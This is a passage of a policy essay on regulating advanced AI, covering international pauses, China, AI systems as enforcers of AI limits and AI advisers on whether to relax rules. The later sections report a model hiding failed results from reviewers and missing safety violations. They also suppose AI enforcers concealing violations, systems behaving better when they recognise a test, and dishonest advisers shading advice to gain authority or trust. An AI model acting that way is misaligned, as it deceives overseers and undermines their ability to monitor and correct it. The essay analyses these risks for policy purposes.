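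Britain is nevertheless putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). That order makes some sense for superintelligence, which one country can't prevent alone, but no sense for benefit claims, because Parliament doesn't need other countries' agreement to require that only caseworkers refuse them.

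### China and the benefits people would give up

The objection about China is strongest against the American bill, which would bind companies in the United States at once but only commit the government to *seek* agreements abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Safety researchers could use those months, but the bill has no provision for what happens afterwards if China doesn't pause too.

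There are some signs that the two governments could agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists (GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*). But rivals can agree to restrain terrorists much more easily than they can agree to restrain themselves. In July, 29 countries signed up to a new AI organisation based in China, without the United States (Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026)).

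Restraint also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, urged governments at the G20 meeting to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than theoretical harm. This is fairly good advice for benefit claims, because the agency can delegate some approvals, count the mistakes and compensate people. It is bad advice for a system that might prevent people from correcting it, because nobody could regulate the system by the time the harm was actual.

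MIRI's draft would leave today's AI in use and allow exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues still concede that a halt would forgo useful abilities, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since governments would track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

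Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 and expects AI to cure major diseases within a decade would reject a long halt, no matter how well its inspections worked.

### When the enforcer is an AI system

Enforcing most of these rules would require a great deal of reading. To learn whether caseworkers are really considering refusals, an inspector would have to examine thousands of files. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to check the code for every training run above 10²² operations. AI can do such work faster than people and may soon do it better, so the strongest enforcer of a limit on AI may be an AI system. Relying on it would be a trust handoff, even if people kept every decision the rule reserved for them.

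The size of that handoff depends on the enforcer's powers. If it can only flag suspicious files, it could still hide violations, but officials could ignore its warnings. If it can halt the claims system, officials have to respond, but a fault could leave thousands of people without money. The agency could reduce that danger by making provisional payments during any halt. An enforcer that could shut down data centres in both the United States and China would be far more dangerous, and its misuse would be harder to undo.

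Current systems are not reliable enough for this role. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it reviewed for the AI Security Institute, and in 51 percent when it could also see a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes down. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look acceptable, much as persuasive sources seem to have misled the dermatologists who used CORA. The institute also found the model hiding failed results from reviewers.

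Adding a second enforcer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each misses 19 of every 100 violations. Together they would miss about 4 if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 19 if they miss the same ones. A government should therefore avoid buying the claims system and its enforcers from the same company, though models from different companies may also share weaknesses because they learn from similar data.

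An older, weaker model might be a safer enforcer because people have had longer to study it and it is less able to deceive them in complex ways. But it would also be worse at detecting deception by a newer model. Inspectors can test either an older or a newer enforcer by planting violations and counting how many it reports, but a system that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

### Asking AI whether to relax the rule

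Officials may also depend on AI when they decide whether a rule should continue. Suppose the agency's 12-week permission is about to lapse and its policy team asks an AI system to assess the evidence. Ignoring the system would be foolish if it is the best analyst available, but its assessment might be biased towards giving AI more authority, or its maker might also sell the claims software.

A recommendation to relax the rule should then make officials slightly more suspicious. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the adviser is honest, and that an honest adviser would recommend relaxing the rule half the time while a dishonest one always would. Among 100 such advisers, 45 honest and 10 dishonest ones would recommend relaxing it, so officials who hear that advice should be only 82 percent sure that their adviser is honest. Advice to keep the rule would be more reassuring, although a dishonest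 adviser might give it to earn trust for a later, more important decision.

Officials can protect themselves by relying on evidence that people collected without the adviser. In the benefits case, that evidence is the caseworkers' random sample. Before it sees the results, the agency can decide what error rate would justify renewal. It can also ask a system from another company to argue the opposite side. These precautions work because a caseworker can still tell whether a claim is valid.

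They would work less well for a decision to lift a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would make that decision depend partly on a consensus among researchers, but AI already does much of the research. Faisal reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development led by AI rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If that continues, experts may base their consensus on experiments that AI systems designed, ran and interpreted. Governments could pay some researchers to repeat the most important experiments without AI, but that would take longer, and officials eager to lift the ban might not wait for the results.
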